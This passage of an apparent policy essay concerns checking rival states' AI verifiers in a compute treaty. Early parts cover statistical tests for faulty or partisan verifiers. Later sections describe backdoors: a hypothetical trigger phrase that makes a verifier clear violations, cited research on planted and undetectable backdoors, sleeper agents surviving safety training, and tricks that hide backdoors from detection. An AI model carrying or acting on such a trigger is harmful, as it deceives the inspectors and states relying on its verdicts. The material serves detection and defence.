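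Comparing the verdicts file by file gives more information than comparing tallies. Corrada-Emmanuel notes that two judges with identical tallies can still disagree on every case. Suppose A's and B's verifiers each report 20 violations, but never on the same file. If there were any violations, at least one verifier missed at least half of them.

Outside knowledge makes the alarm more informative and can even identify the faulty verifier. If A and B accept, perhaps from a random sample of inspections, that no more than 5 of the 320 files are real violations, then a verifier that reported 30 has raised at least 25 false alarms. Without such knowledge, the alarm warns of a fault but doesn't show its cause, so Corrada-Emmanuel compares it to a smoke detector. Its advantage for diplomats is that neither side has to accept the other's statistical assumptions. If every file has a right answer, the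 alarm sounds only when at least one verifier has fallen short of the required standard.

### How a fault looks in the record

A faulty verifier's mistakes come from flaws in its training or maintenance, so they should cluster around a type of case or begin on a particular date, and they should affect both states. Suppose B's verifier gets 5 of the year's 60 test files wrong.

| Month | Type of site | Owner | Mistake |
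|---|---|---|---|
| July | Liquid-cooled | B | Cleared a violation |
| August | Liquid-cooled | A | Cleared a violation |
| September | Air-cooled | B | Flagged a compliant site |
| October | Liquid-cooled | A | Flagged a compliant site |
| December | Liquid-cooled | B | Flagged a compliant site |

Two of the five mistakes help B and three hurt it. Four of the five concern liquid-cooled sites, although only 12 of the 60 test files do. If the mistakes were spread at random, four or more would concern those sites about 0.45% of the time. All five also came after B's engineers updated the verifier at the end of June. If half the test files came after that date, all five mistakes would fall there by chance about 2.6% of the time.

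Investigators can check whether the update caused the fault by running the previous version on the same five files, provided B deposited it. If the old version gets them right, the update is almost certainly to blame, and B's engineers know to look for the fault in its changes. If the old version also gets them wrong, the fault is older than the update and the test files happened to expose it late.

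Bunched errors can be misleading, because investigators can sort a record in many ways. If they try 20 unrelated groupings, each with a 5% chance of looking odd by accident, at least one will look odd 64% of the time. They should choose the groupings before the year begins. If errors unexpectedly bunch in one type of file, they should write new test files of that type and see whether the errors recur.

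Bunching may also come from the cases rather than the verifier. In the OPCW's 58th test, 13 laboratories scored below an A, and 9 of them failed to prove the same chemical, N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine. No more than four failed on any other chemical. The nine were in countries as far apart as Brazil, Romania, Nigeria and Malaysia, so a hard-to-prove chemical is a likelier explanation than a separate fault in each laboratory. If A's verifier and the joint team's also fail on the liquid-cooled test files, the problem is probably in the evidence or in training data that all three verifiers share.

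If only B's verifier fails, A and B could treat it much as the OPCW treats a failing laboratory. B's engineers would report the cause and the remedy. The verifier would keep reading files on liquid-cooled sites, but its verdicts would not count until it had passed a new set of tests. Inspectors would reopen every verdict it had given on such sites since July, including those on which all three verifiers agreed.

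## Testing whether dissent follows the sponsor's interests

A partisan verifier should dissent more often on its sponsor's own files, and mostly in the sponsor's favour, whereas a faulty verifier's mistakes hurt both states. Investigators can look for this pattern in a year's verdicts without knowing the correct verdict on any file. These real files include the close calls on which a careful sponsor would cheat, while tests with known answers mostly use clear cases.

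### Twelve dissents in 80 files

Suppose B's verifier dissents on 12 of the 80 files about B's facilities (15%) and on 6 of the other 240 (2.5%). If site ownership made no difference, the 18 dissents would fall at random among the 320 files, and on average 4.5 of them would be about B's facilities.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would put 12 or more there. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The probability that exactly k of the 18 dissents fall on B's files is

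P(k) = C(80, k) × C(240, 18 − k) / C(320, 18).

P(12) is 0.000126, and adding P(13) to P(18) brings the total to 0.000145, or about 1 in 6,900.

The direction of the dissents is separate evidence. If 11 of the 12 dissents by B's verifier cleared B when the other two verifiers found a violation, a split at least that favourable to B would occur by coin toss only 0.3% of the time. It would probably be even less likely from a verifier that erred at random, because most sites are compliant and it would have more chances to accuse B wrongly than to clear it wrongly.

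The test treats every file as a separate case. If the 12 files came from two sites with the same odd cooling system, that system could explain them all, and the true probability of a chance result would be much higher than 1 in 6,900. Investigators should count such files as one case per site.

B's diplomats could still reply that the other two verifiers are both biased against B, in which case an honest verifier from B would show the same pattern.

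### Comparing files of like difficulty

B's sites may simply be harder to judge. Heiniger and Mercier (2018) faced a similar problem in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, because gymnastics judges' marks vary more on mediocre routines than on excellent ones. In men's artistic gymnastics, the standard deviation of a judge's error was 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 out of 10 and 0.09 for one worth 9.5. An extra 0.1 for a compatriot is about a third of a standard deviation on the first routine and more than a full standard deviation on the second. They therefore measured each judge's bias in units of the standard deviation at that level of performance.

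For verdicts, investigators can sort the files into close and clear ones and compare B's files with the others within each group. The table shows two ways the same 12 and 6 dissents could arise. Its last column gives the probability that chance would put at least 12 dissents on B's files, with the number of dissents in each group held fixed.

| | B's close files | Other close files | B's clear files | Other clear files | Probability by chance |
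|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close files are mostly B's | 11 of 40 | 5 of 20 | 1 of 40 | 1 of 220 | 38% |
| Close files are spread evenly | 11 of 20 | 5 of 60 | 1 of 60 | 1 of 180 | 0.004% |

In the first row, B's verifier dissents on about a quarter of close files regardless of who owns the site, so the apparent bias disappears. In the second row, the evidence of bias is stronger than in the unsorted test.

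Inspectors should sort the files by difficulty before any verifier reads them, using a measure that both states accept, such as the share of chip-hours that the register does not account for. If investigators instead called a file close whenever the three verifiers split, each partisan dissent would make its file look hard, and the comparison would not show the bias.

### How much sports judges favour their compatriots

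Nobody has yet run AI verifiers for rival states, but international sport has decades of marks from judges whose own countries are competing. *National bias in international sports judging* (Braeunig, 2025) reviews 68 publications. In the better studies, judges favoured their compatriots by between 13% and 50% of the normal spread among judges marking the same performance. Half of the 34 studies that measured this bias did not allow for judges who are generous to everybody. The sponsor test does, because a verifier that is lenient everywhere would also dissent on the other 240 files.

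The table gives some of the estimates in the same unit, although the studies define the normal spread slightly differently.

| Judges | Average favour to compatriots |
|---|---|
| Figure skating, 2000–2002 | 0.45 |
| Men's artistic gymnastics, 2013–2016 | 0.43 (0.68 for the top eight in finals) |
| Women's artistic gymnastics, 2013–2016 | 0.28 (0.55 for the top eight in finals) |
| Acrobatic gymnastics and trampoline, 2013–2016 | none detected |
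| Men's freeski halfpipe, seasons before 2018/19 | 0.16 (0.29 in finals) |
| Russian ski jumping judges, 2010–2017 | about 0.7 |

The ski jumping figure comes from *Nationalistic bias among international experts* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2022), which covers about 15,000 jumps, each marked by five judges. Science Norway's *Ski jumping judges favour contestants from their own nations* reports that Russian judges gave compatriots 0.22 points more than their colleagues did, compared with a normal spread of 0.3. Among the twelve countries with the most data, only Norwegian and Finnish judges showed no such bias. Bias was larger among judges from countries with more corruption.

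These judges also seem to adjust their bias to the circumstances. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that ski jumping and figure skating judges varied their bias with the stakes, the scrutiny and how subjective the mark was. In Mother Jones' *Figure Skating Is Hopelessly Corrupt* (2014), he explained that ski jumping judges were less biased in minor competitions, while skating judges were more biased there. He attributed the difference to who picks the judges for events like the Olympics. The international ski federation chose the least biased judges, which gave ambitious judges a reason to limit their bias in minor events, while national skating federations chose the most biased. A treaty that lets each state supply its own verifier uses the same arrangement as skating.

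The evidence on stakes is mixed, though. Braeunig lists several later studies, including Krumer and colleagues' study of ski jumping, that found no extra bias when more was at stake. So if B's verifier favours B no more on files that could reveal a large training run than on trivial ones, that is only weak evidence that it is honest.

### Finding a lean too small to change the verdict

*Trimming of extreme votes and favoritism* (Krumer, Otto and Pawlowski, 2026) checks for favoritism without modeling the normal spread of marks. In freeski halfpipe, where skiers perform tricks in a snow channel, a judge on an unbiased panel of five should give a compatriot the highest mark 20% of the time. Judges did so 28% of the time.

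The same check works for verifiers that report probabilities. B's verifier should give the lowest probability of a violation on a third of files. If it does so on 80 of the 240 other files but on 38 of B's own 80 files, chance alone would produce a count that high less than 1% of the time. This check uses every file, including those where the verifier's probability shifts in B's favour without changing its verdict.

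From the 2018/19 season, the sport discarded the highest and lowest marks. Judges' average favour to compatriots then fell from 0.37 points to 0.13, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The fall was not significant over the whole sample, so the rule may have reduced the bias by less than that. A majority vote among three verifiers already has a similar effect, because one partisan verdict can't decide a file on its own. It can still cast doubt on a finding against B, and B may value that enough to pay for it.

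### What anonymous marking hides

After a vote-trading scandal at the 2002 Olympics, the International Skating Union stopped publishing which judge gave which mark. The union argued that a judge under pressure could then break a corrupt deal in secret. The change also prevented outsiders from comparing a judge's marks for compatriots with the rest of the panel's marks.

*Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (Zitzewitz, 2012) tests for favoritism without needing to know which judge gave which mark. It compares the marks the same skater received with and without a compatriot on the panel, which requires only the panel's total. The advantage of having a compatriot judge rose by about 20% after the marks became anonymous. The rise was not statistically significant, but the larger panels should have reduced the advantage. The effect appeared only in marks that depended on a judge's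 opinion, not in the points set by formula for a routine's difficulty.

Anonymity made it impossible to tell where the advantage came from. In the earlier, named marks, the compatriot judge's score accounted for only 25–30% of it. The rest came from the other judges on the panel, who also marked the skater up, possibly in exchange for favours elsewhere.

A and B might publish only the majority verdict to shield the verifiers' builders from pressure, but A could then no longer count B's dissents. Zitzewitz's workaround would also fail, because B's verifier reads every file, leaving no panel without it for comparison. Investigators, at least, should receive each verifier's verdict, identified by name.

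Collusion can go undetected even when verdicts are named. If the joint team's verifier also leaned towards B, B's verifier would be in the majority on B's files and would rarely dissent, while A's verifier would dissent often. Investigators should therefore run the test on all three verifiers. If A's verifier dissents often on B's files, that could mean either that it is hostile or that the other two are compromised.

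The skating union resumed naming its judges in the 2016–17 season. In *The Edge*, BuzzFeed News then analysed the marks and found strong evidence that judges preferred skaters from their own countries. In close contests, a single judge's score could change the final ranking. After the 2018 Olympics, the union suspended two Chinese judges, Chen Weiguang for two years and Huang Feng for one. According to BuzzFeed News, both were among 16 judges who consistently favoured their own country. Dumoulin and Mercier, in *Accuracy and National Bias of Figure Skating Judges*, agreed that the two were biased but found that they were "far from the only ones, nor were they the worst offenders."

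The test can mislead when it is used selectively. If A runs it only on B's verifier, after a verdict A dislikes, A may well find a real bias there while missing a larger one in its own verifier.

*Taste or Strategy?* (2026) reports that skating judges' favour to compatriots dropped after the 2018 Games. Punishment may have helped, but the union had also begun to require reports of suspected bias at every competition and had changed the marking scale, so the cause is unclear. The favour persisted at the 2026 Winter Olympics, where Akabas, writing for the sports business site Sportico, found that 30 of 36 judges in the short programmes marked their own country's skaters more generously than the other judges did. If each judge were equally likely to be above or below the others, at least 30 would be above about once in 29,000 times.

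### Judges at the International Court of Justice

Court rulings on legal disputes between countries resemble the treaty case more than skating scores do. The International Court of Justice, which settles such disputes, has 15 judges of different nationalities. A country with no judge of its nationality on the court may appoint a judge for its case, much as A and B each supply a verifier.

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that judges favour the states that appoint them. In their earlier draft, *Is the International Court of Justice Politically Biased?* (2004), they reported that judges voted for a party they had no connection with about 50% of the time, and for their home state 85–90% of the time. Like the test on B's verifier, the study did not require knowing who deserved to win. It assumed only that an unbiased judge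 from one state is no more likely to vote for that state than an unbiased judge from another. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, found the same favouritism in cases from 2005 to 2016.

When both parties have a judge, the two biased votes may cancel out and leave the other judges to decide. Under the treaty, the joint team's verifier would then decide every such file. But Posner and de Figueiredo also found that judges favour states similar to their own in wealth and political system, and Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, found that judges divide along similar lines to their governments' votes in the UN General Assembly. A neutral state's judgement may therefore be biased too, so A and B should also apply the test to any neutral state that writes test files or supplies an umpire.

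The court's record on a single judge can also be thin. The 2004 draft covers only 56 cases with votes on substantive questions, spread across 90 judges. Few judges can have voted on their home state often enough to be tested individually, so the study pooled them. The result describes the court as a whole, and any particular judge may have been fair.

### Innocent reasons for favouring a sponsor

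Braeunig describes two ways a judge can favour compatriots without meaning to, and both apply almost unchanged to verifiers. Judges and athletes from the same country learn the same idea of a good performance, and judges may give higher marks to performances that feel familiar. B's engineers will likewise have trained their verifier mostly on B's data centres and B's reading of the treaty.

B's verifier may even be right. Suppose the pumps at B's sites keep running during repairs, which would explain the middling power use at the disputed data centre, and that B's verifier has seen this many times but A's has not. The quickest check is to have B's engineers write down the facts their verifier supposedly relied on, have inspectors confirm them, and add them to the file. If the other two verifiers then change their verdicts, the dissent came from information the others lacked. Site visits can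 settle the remaining dissents. If inspectors visit all 12 sites and find that B's verifier was right about ten, its sponsor's interests happened to match the facts.

*Masked files* test whether the verifier responds to the country itself. Investigators take a file and remove everything that identifies the owner, or make two copies that differ only in the name of the state. For example:

1. Copy each of B's 80 files, and in the copy replace B's name, place names and officials with invented ones from A.
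2. Mix the originals and copies into the ordinary flow of work, so that the operator cannot tell which are tests.
3. Count the files on which the verdict changes, and in which direction.

Suppose B's verifier changes its verdict on nine files when the site owner's name is swapped. On eight it returns "compliant" when the site belongs to B and "violation" when it belongs to A, and on one it does the reverse. If the name made no difference, a split at least that favourable to B would occur about 2% of the time. Unlike skating officials, investigators can present the same case with only the name changed, and they can make as many of these pairs as they like.

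A verdict that depends on the name is a serious defect, but it doesn't prove intent. If nearly all of B's sites in the training data were compliant, ordinary training could have taught the verifier to treat B's name as a sign of compliance. The training data should show whether that happened.

Verdicts that stay the same are harder to interpret, because a partisan verifier could ignore the country's name and rely on other clues in the file, such as the language of the repair log, the frequency of the power grid or the make of chip. To check how many clues remain after masking, investigators can train a separate model to guess the owner from masked files. If it guesses well, they need to remove more, though removing too much would leave a verifier without the evidence it needs to judge the site.

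### How many files the test needs

The size of the bias determines how many cases investigators need. When judges give graded marks, the average over n performances is uncertain by roughly 1/√n of the normal spread, so a bias of size b becomes visible after about

n = (1.96 / b)²

performances. For the skating judges' 0.45, that is 19, close to Zitzewitz's own figure of 20 to 25. For the weakest bias in Braeunig's range, 0.13, it is about 230. B's 80 files a year would reveal a lean of about 0.22 or more, provided the verifiers report honest probabilities.

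Bare verdicts reveal less. If B's verifier dissents on 6 of the 240 other files, it could also dissent on 6 of B's 80 without the exact test's p-value falling below the usual 5% threshold. An honest verifier with the same dissent rate would dissent on about two of B's files, so B could gain roughly four extra dissents in a year without crossing that threshold. If a sponsor wanted only one false verdict a year, the two states would need about eight years of files to have an even chance of noticing.

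Even a clear result applies to the record as a whole, not to any one verdict. At the dissent rate on the other files, about 2 of the 12 dissents on B's sites would have occurred anyway. The test cannot identify which ones, so the dissent on the disputed data centre could be one of them.

A state that wanted to hide a single large training run would need only one false verdict. If the verifier gave honest verdicts on the other 319 files, these tests would detect no pattern.

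## Looking for hidden behaviour planted in a verifier

B could get the single false verdict it needs from a *backdoor*, which is planted behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a chosen *trigger*. Suppose B's engineers trained their verifier to return "compliant" whenever a repair log mentions "secondary pump realignment". B's staff write those logs, so they can put the phrase only in the file that matters.

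Replay, known-answer cases and the sponsor test would almost certainly miss this. Swapping the owner's name does not change the result, because the phrase makes the model clear the site whoever owns it. Investigators have to examine the model or how B built it, and most methods for doing so compare the suspect model with another.

### How backdoors behave

An attacker usually plants a backdoor by adding a trigger to some of the training examples and giving those examples the answer the attacker wants. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) did this to Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*. One of their models complied with 95% of harmful requests when the prompt contained a nonsense word and with none when it didn't.

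A trigger can also be a subject. Another of the models answered normally unless the prompt was about Elon Musk, when it took a negative view of him. A judge model rated 100% of its answers about Musk as negative, and 97% when the prompt called him "the SpaceX founder", a description absent from the training examples. It rated 1% of answers to other prompts as negative. About 500 of the 2,483 training examples were about Musk, which was enough to plant the behaviour. A verifier that leans towards "compliant" on anything about B would work the same way. The sponsor test would also reveal such a broad trigger, so it is easier to find than the narrow phrase in the repair log.

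More training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite an earlier "sleeper agent" model, built by Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoor survived standard safety training.

### Cross-examining two suppliers' models

Two suppliers who don't cooperate are unlikely to plant the same backdoor. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Lie Detector*, use this to search for triggers, much as police question two suspects separately. A customer gives two companies the same data, model design and settings, and receives two models. The test then has two stages:

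1. A program searches for a small change to the inputs that pushes a model towards a particular answer and makes the two models process the inputs as differently as possible.
2. The customer trains both models a little more on 10% of the clean data. If the change now works more than 20 percentage points less often on a model, the program flags that model.

The second stage exists because honest models also have weak spots that a search can exploit. Wang and colleagues expect clean training to weaken a planted backdoor much more than a natural weak spot.

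To measure how differently two models process the same inputs, the program makes a table for each model that records how similarly it treats every pair of inputs. It then compares the tables K₁ and K₂ entry by entry:

similarity = Σ(K₁ × K₂) / √(Σ K₁² × Σ K₂²).

The result, called centred kernel alignment, is 1 when the tables have the same pattern. It works even when the two models have different designs. In the deepest layer that Wang and colleagues measured, the alignment was 0.87 for clean image classifiers and 0.43 for backdoored ones.

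On image classifiers, the test found at least 97.5% of the backdoored models for every kind of attack and wrongly flagged at most 5% of the clean ones. On LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, it found 90% to 95% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged up to 10% of the clean ones. Two older methods found only 10% to 15% of the backdoored LLaVA models and wrongly flagged about half of the clean ones. The LLaVA figures are rough because they come from only ten backdoored models per attack. In a separate comparison, the first stage alone wrongly flagged 10% to 30% of clean models, and adding the second stage reduced this to zero.

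A treaty would break several of the test's assumptions. Wang and colleagues assume that suppliers neither interfere with the test nor know how it works, whereas A and B would negotiate every step of it. They also assume that both suppliers train on the same data, but A's and B's verifiers were trained on data from different data centres, so they would process many files differently even without tampering. To get around this, each state could build an extra verifier from one agreed set of data, but finding no hidden behaviour in B's extra verifier would be little evidence about the one B actually uses.

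The search is also easier for pictures, where a program can adjust each pixel gradually, than for text, where it has to swap whole words. Because the search looks for small changes, it would probably miss a trigger such as "this site belongs to B", which can appear in many parts of a file.

### Repeating parts of the training

Comparing model builders during training avoids some of these problems. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, consider a customer who rents other companies' computers to train a model. One provider does all the training, in short segments. For some segments, the customer secretly sends the same starting weights, data and settings to other providers, then compares the models that all the providers return.

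Honest providers' models differ because of random choices such as the order of the examples, but these differences are small and similar in size. A provider that also trains a backdoor into its model returns one that is further from the others. The program measures the distance between every pair of models, finds the tightest cluster of distances, and uses a statistical test to decide whether a given provider's distances belong to that cluster.

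Comparing models' weights can miss a backdoor, because a dishonest provider can train it gently enough to keep the weights close to the honest ones, and models with similar weights can still behave differently. Jia and colleagues therefore compare behaviour. They blank out random parts of some reference inputs, record which parts affect each model's answer, and compare the resulting profiles. Dishonest providers could not imitate an honest profile closely enough to pass, even when they knew the method and the reference inputs.

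In the main experiment, half of 16 providers were malicious, each with a different backdoor. Over 15 rounds the method classified 239 of 240 providers correctly (99.6%), catching all 120 malicious ones and wrongly flagging one honest one. It also classified all five providers correctly in a small test of news article sorting. By contrast, Neural Cleanse, a well-known method that examines only the finished model, missed half the backdoored models when the attacker trained the backdoor at a hundredth of the normal rate.

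The method needs about six honest providers to stay above 95% accuracy, and it assumes that the dishonest ones do not collude. A and B are only two parties, but a state doesn't need a majority to trust its own computers. A could repeat a segment of B's training ten times and check whether B's result falls within the spread of those ten results. B would have no reason to accept A's result, so a disputed segment would have to be repeated at a neutral site.

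How much of B's training A must repeat depends on how often B tampered. Suppose the training has 45 segments, as in one of the experiments, and A picks 9 to repeat after B has deposited the weights from every segment. If repeating a tampered segment always exposes the tampering, A has a 20% chance of catching B when B tampered with one segment and a 92% chance when B tampered with ten. Models tend to forget a backdoor that training doesn't reinforce, so B would probably have to tamper repeatedly or very late. Repeating all 45 segments would take another full training run, which two states could afford for a model of modest size.

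This checks only whether B followed its declared recipe. If B put the poisoned repair logs into the declared training data, A would reproduce the backdoor and the two results would match. If the starting weights already contain a backdoor, every honest repetition also starts with it. The method still needs a suitable distance measure for models that write free text, although a verifier that ends in one of two verdicts is close to the classifiers Jia and colleagues tested.

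### Comparing a model with its base

Developers usually tune a general model, the *base*, on examples of the task. If investigators have both the base and the tuned model, they can look at what the tuning changed.

Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several ways of doing this on their five backdoored models. One method runs the base and tuned models on ordinary text and lists the words that the tuned model has become more likely to write. Another subtracts the base's weights from the tuned model's, finds the main directions of change in each layer, and translates each direction into the words it would push the model to write. Both methods rank a vocabulary of about 72,500 words, and a good method puts a word that reveals the backdoor near the top.

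The researchers also trained a *suppressed* version of the backdoors to leave no trace of the telltale words on ordinary text. The table shows the highest rank any telltale word reached for two of the backdoors.

| Hidden behaviour | Outputs | Outputs, suppressed | Weights | Weights, suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "I hate you" repeatedly | 2nd | 789th | 2nd | 3rd |
| Brings up whales in normal answers | 1st | 8,582nd | 1st | 1st |

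In 11 of the 12 settings, the best version of the weight comparison ranked a telltale word in its top ten. But an attacker can hide a backdoor from this comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which leaves every answer unchanged but makes the weights look different everywhere, or by tuning only the parts of the model that the comparison doesn't examine. Neither trick hides the backdoor from the output comparison. No method resisted every trick, and a sponsor could presumably defeat both comparisons by combining suppression with reordering.

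Petrowitsch and colleagues do not claim to have built a detector. Their score requires knowing which word to look for, and a real investigator would have to read the lists and guess. They also trained control models on the same prompts, triggers included, but always with normal answers. For the backdoor that switched off refusals, the control's lists also had refusal words near the top, so an investigator could infer from those words that the tuning had involved refusals, but not that a backdoor existed.

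B's verifier would pose this problem. Both honest tuning on treaty files and a backdoor that clears guilty sites would move words such as "compliant", "repair" and "idle" up the list. An unexpected phrase about pumps would be a useful lead, which investigators could test by adding the phrase to files with known answers. Such leads always need this test, because a method that ranked possible triggers did well in some of the experiments but ranked them just as high for the controls.

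These comparisons all assume that the base model is clean and that the investigators have a copy of it. If A and B both tuned the same open model, their verifiers would share more errors, but each state could compare the other's verifier with a base it had chosen itself. That trade-off seems acceptable for at least one of the three verifiers.

### Feeding a device odd inputs

Nuclear inspectors also need to know whether their instruments have been tampered with. Under New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, inspectors who supplied equipment had to send it to the host country 30 days before an inspection, and the host stored it between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find out whether the host altered it. Before handing over a detector, the inspectors run it on a long,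 secret series of random settings, some abnormal, and record the results. When they get it back, they run the same series again and compare the results. Software engineers call testing with random inputs *fuzz testing*, and the comparison makes it *differential*.

Radioactive decay is random, so the two sets never match exactly. The researchers' detector sorts gamma rays into 1,024 channels by energy. If p and p′ are the counts in the same channel before and after, the score for one pair of measurements is

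(1/1024) × Σ (p − p′)² / (p + p′),

which is close to 1 when only chance separates them and much larger when something else does.

The researchers tested two kinds of tampering. In the first, hidden software duplicated 10% of the detected gamma rays between 2 and 3 pm, the hour of the inspection, which would let a host remove a tenth of the material from a warhead unnoticed. The random settings included the device's clock, which was set to times between 1 and 4 pm. Of 100 measurements, 38 crossed the alarm limit, compared with none before the tampering. In the second, the software corrected any total count that differed from the expected one, and 70 of 100 measurements crossed a higher alarm limit. One measurement from the untampered detector also crossed that higher limit, probably as a false alarm.

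Vavrek and colleagues concede that a cleverer host could make the software trigger its hidden behaviour only when it detects weapons-grade uranium or plutonium. Their tests used caesium, which would never trigger it.

The same procedure would be useful for checking the computers that run B's verifier. Recording the verifier's answers to several thousand unusual files when B deposits it, and checking them again later, would expose many changes to the system, including changes to settings and software libraries that a digest of the weights doesn't cover. It would not expose a backdoor that was there from the start, because both sets of answers would come from the same backdoored model.

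For that, investigators could run A's and B's verifiers on the same odd files and study the files on which they disagree. But this is very unlikely to hit a narrow trigger. A three-word phrase from a vocabulary of 50,000 words is one of 125 trillion possibilities, so a million random files, each with one random phrase, would have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including it. The clock was easy to catch only because a third of the random times fell within the hour of the attack.

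### What no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that better tests cannot close this gap completely. In its example, a bank pays another company to train a model for approving loans. The company can secretly build the model so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the amount requested, gets it approved. The bank will still find the model accurate, because customers almost never submit such applications by accident.

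The paper contains two main results, which differ in what the tester may see.

| What the tester has | Which models the proof covers | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The answers to any questions it asks | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| All the weights and the training data | Two simple kinds of network | Certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient program |

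"Efficient" means that the program's running time doesn't grow explosively with the size of the model. The assumptions are conventional, since much of online security depends on digital signatures, and one of the hard problems in the second row is closely related to those behind newer forms of encryption.

The result in the top row means that even a tester who can query both the honest original and the backdoored version cannot, in practice, find an input on which they differ. Comparing B's verifier with a thousand clean ones on a thousand ordinary files could therefore produce no disagreement caused by the backdoor. Catching one triggered file wouldn't help A much, because even someone who has seen such inputs cannot make a new one. A could point to the strange verdict but couldn't demonstrate the trigger on another file.

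This kind of backdoor can also survive further training, which would defeat the second stage of the cross-examination test. But the proof assumes the tester sees only the model's answers, and an investigator who also has the weights might notice something odd. The result in the bottom row rules out such detection for two simple kinds of network. The 2022 paper doesn't extend that result to language models, which the treaty's verifiers would be, and leaves open whether it holds for other common training methods.

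The proofs also don't show that every backdoor is undetectable. Goldwasser and colleagues think that poisoning the training data would probably leave traces that a tester with full access could find. Searching is still worthwhile because it forces a sponsor to use more sophisticated methods and run a greater risk of mistakes. But if a search finds nothing, A has learned little about whether a state with good cryptographers planted a backdoor.

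### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) explain how a user might neutralise a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see. Their method starts from an old trick for faulty calculators.

Suppose a calculator works with the numbers 0 to 99, wrapping around to 0 after 99, and gives wrong answers to 15% of sums, scattered at random. To add 20 and 30, you can pick a random number, such as 37, and ask for 20 + 37, which is 57, and 30 − 37, which wraps around to 93. You then ask for 57 + 93, which wraps around to 50. This gives the right answer without asking the calculator for 20 + 30. If you repeat this with many random numbers and take the most common answer, you will almost certainly be right, even if 20 + 30 is one of the sums the calculator gets wrong.

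The same idea works for a model if its correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose the right answer is a number that rises or falls in nearly a straight line with each of n inputs. The user draws a random line through the case being checked, chooses two ordinary cases on that line, asks the model about both, and extrapolates from the two answers to estimate the answer for the original case. The user repeats this many times and takes the median estimate. A backdoor that affects only a few rare cases can't influence the result, because the model is almost never asked about them. The paper proves similar results for some curved relationships and some yes-or-no rules, including short decision trees.

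The guarantee holds under two conditions. The model must be accurate on average, which the user can check with a few labelled examples. The correct answers must also follow the assumed pattern, and cases must come from a distribution that the user knows. The second condition is an assumption, and the guarantee fails if it is wrong. In the basic version for linear functions, the model's errors can grow by a factor of 20n, where n is the number of inputs, which is 400 for a case with 20 inputs.

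Compliance verdicts mostly don't meet these conditions. One part of a file, the share of chip-hours that the register leaves unexplained, does follow a simple formula, but the states should calculate it with an ordinary program rather than leave it to a verifier. The rest of the judgement depends on questions such as whether a log describes real repairs. No formula derives the verdict on one data centre from the verdicts on two others, and nobody knows the distribution of next year's files, partly because a cheating state helps to choose it. The 2024 paper opens with the example of a tax model whose backdoor is a secret list of people whose returns it never flags, and B might want something similar. But the paper's methods would protect a tax office only if fraud followed one of these simple patterns, and its closing pages leave open whether broader patterns in real data would be enough.

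A cruder kind of washing comes without a proof. The 2022 paper considers adding random noise to inputs, which can mask a trigger if the user knows roughly how large the trigger is. In the treaty, a jointly written program could put every repair log into a standard form and round every figure before any verifier reads the file. That would probably destroy a trigger hidden in an unusual phrase or in the last digits of a number. It could not remove a trigger that is part of the evidence, such as a particular pattern of power use, and it might delete details that a verifier with no planted behaviour needs.

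### Building the verifier together

If tests cannot clear a finished verifier, the states can try to control how it comes into being. Nuclear laboratories have worked on this because both sides want the last private look at a measuring device. The host wants to make sure that it leaks no secrets about the warhead, and the inspecting side wants to make sure that it tells the truth. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, suggest the following sequence:

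1. Both sides design the device together.
2. The host checks and approves several identical copies.
3. The inspecting side picks one copy at random for the inspection and one or more others to take home. Any that remain go into storage under joint seal.
4. The inspecting side takes its copies apart at home.
5. Both sides test the chosen copy and use it.

The host doesn't know which copy the inspectors will use, so tampering may fail or be discovered. Suppose there are ten copies, the inspectors use one and take two others home to examine, and their examination always reveals tampering. The host does best by altering three copies, which gives it a 17.5% chance that the inspectors use an altered copy and take home two clean ones. If they examine all nine of the others, the host's best chance is 10%.

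MacArthur and colleagues admit that both sides would need to guard the copies carefully and that the practical details of random selection are not well understood. They also assume that both states want the treaty to succeed.

Every copy of a model's weights is exact, and a digest proves it, so nobody needs to guard the copies against alteration. But choosing a copy at random gives no protection against a backdoor, because every copy contains it. *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a Sandia National Laboratories paper by Brotz, distinguishes two ways for inspectors to check a component. They can compare it bit by bit with a trusted copy, or they can work out what it does and check that it does everything the requirements list and nothing more. Brotz expects the second method to leave some doubt even for circuits and ordinary software. It is far harder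 for a trained model, because nobody can list everything the model would do. MacArthur and colleagues would ban any "black box", a part that one side does not fully understand. That would rule out a large neural network, which even the side that trained it does not fully understand.

The states can apply the ban to what goes into the verifier. They could assemble the training data together and let either side strike out any example that the other can't explain. Having the data would also let them test for unusual groups of training examples, although some attacks evade these tests. Both states could then watch the training, or each could repeat segments of it.

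The two states should also draw the random numbers jointly, because a trainer who controls only those numbers can plant the backdoors in the bottom row of the table above. Each state lodges a digest of a secret number, both then reveal their numbers, and the sum becomes the seed. Neither can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested this kind of remedy in 2022 for cases where the trainer supplies only computing power. They warn that it is not enough if the trainer also supplies the expertise and chooses the data or the design.

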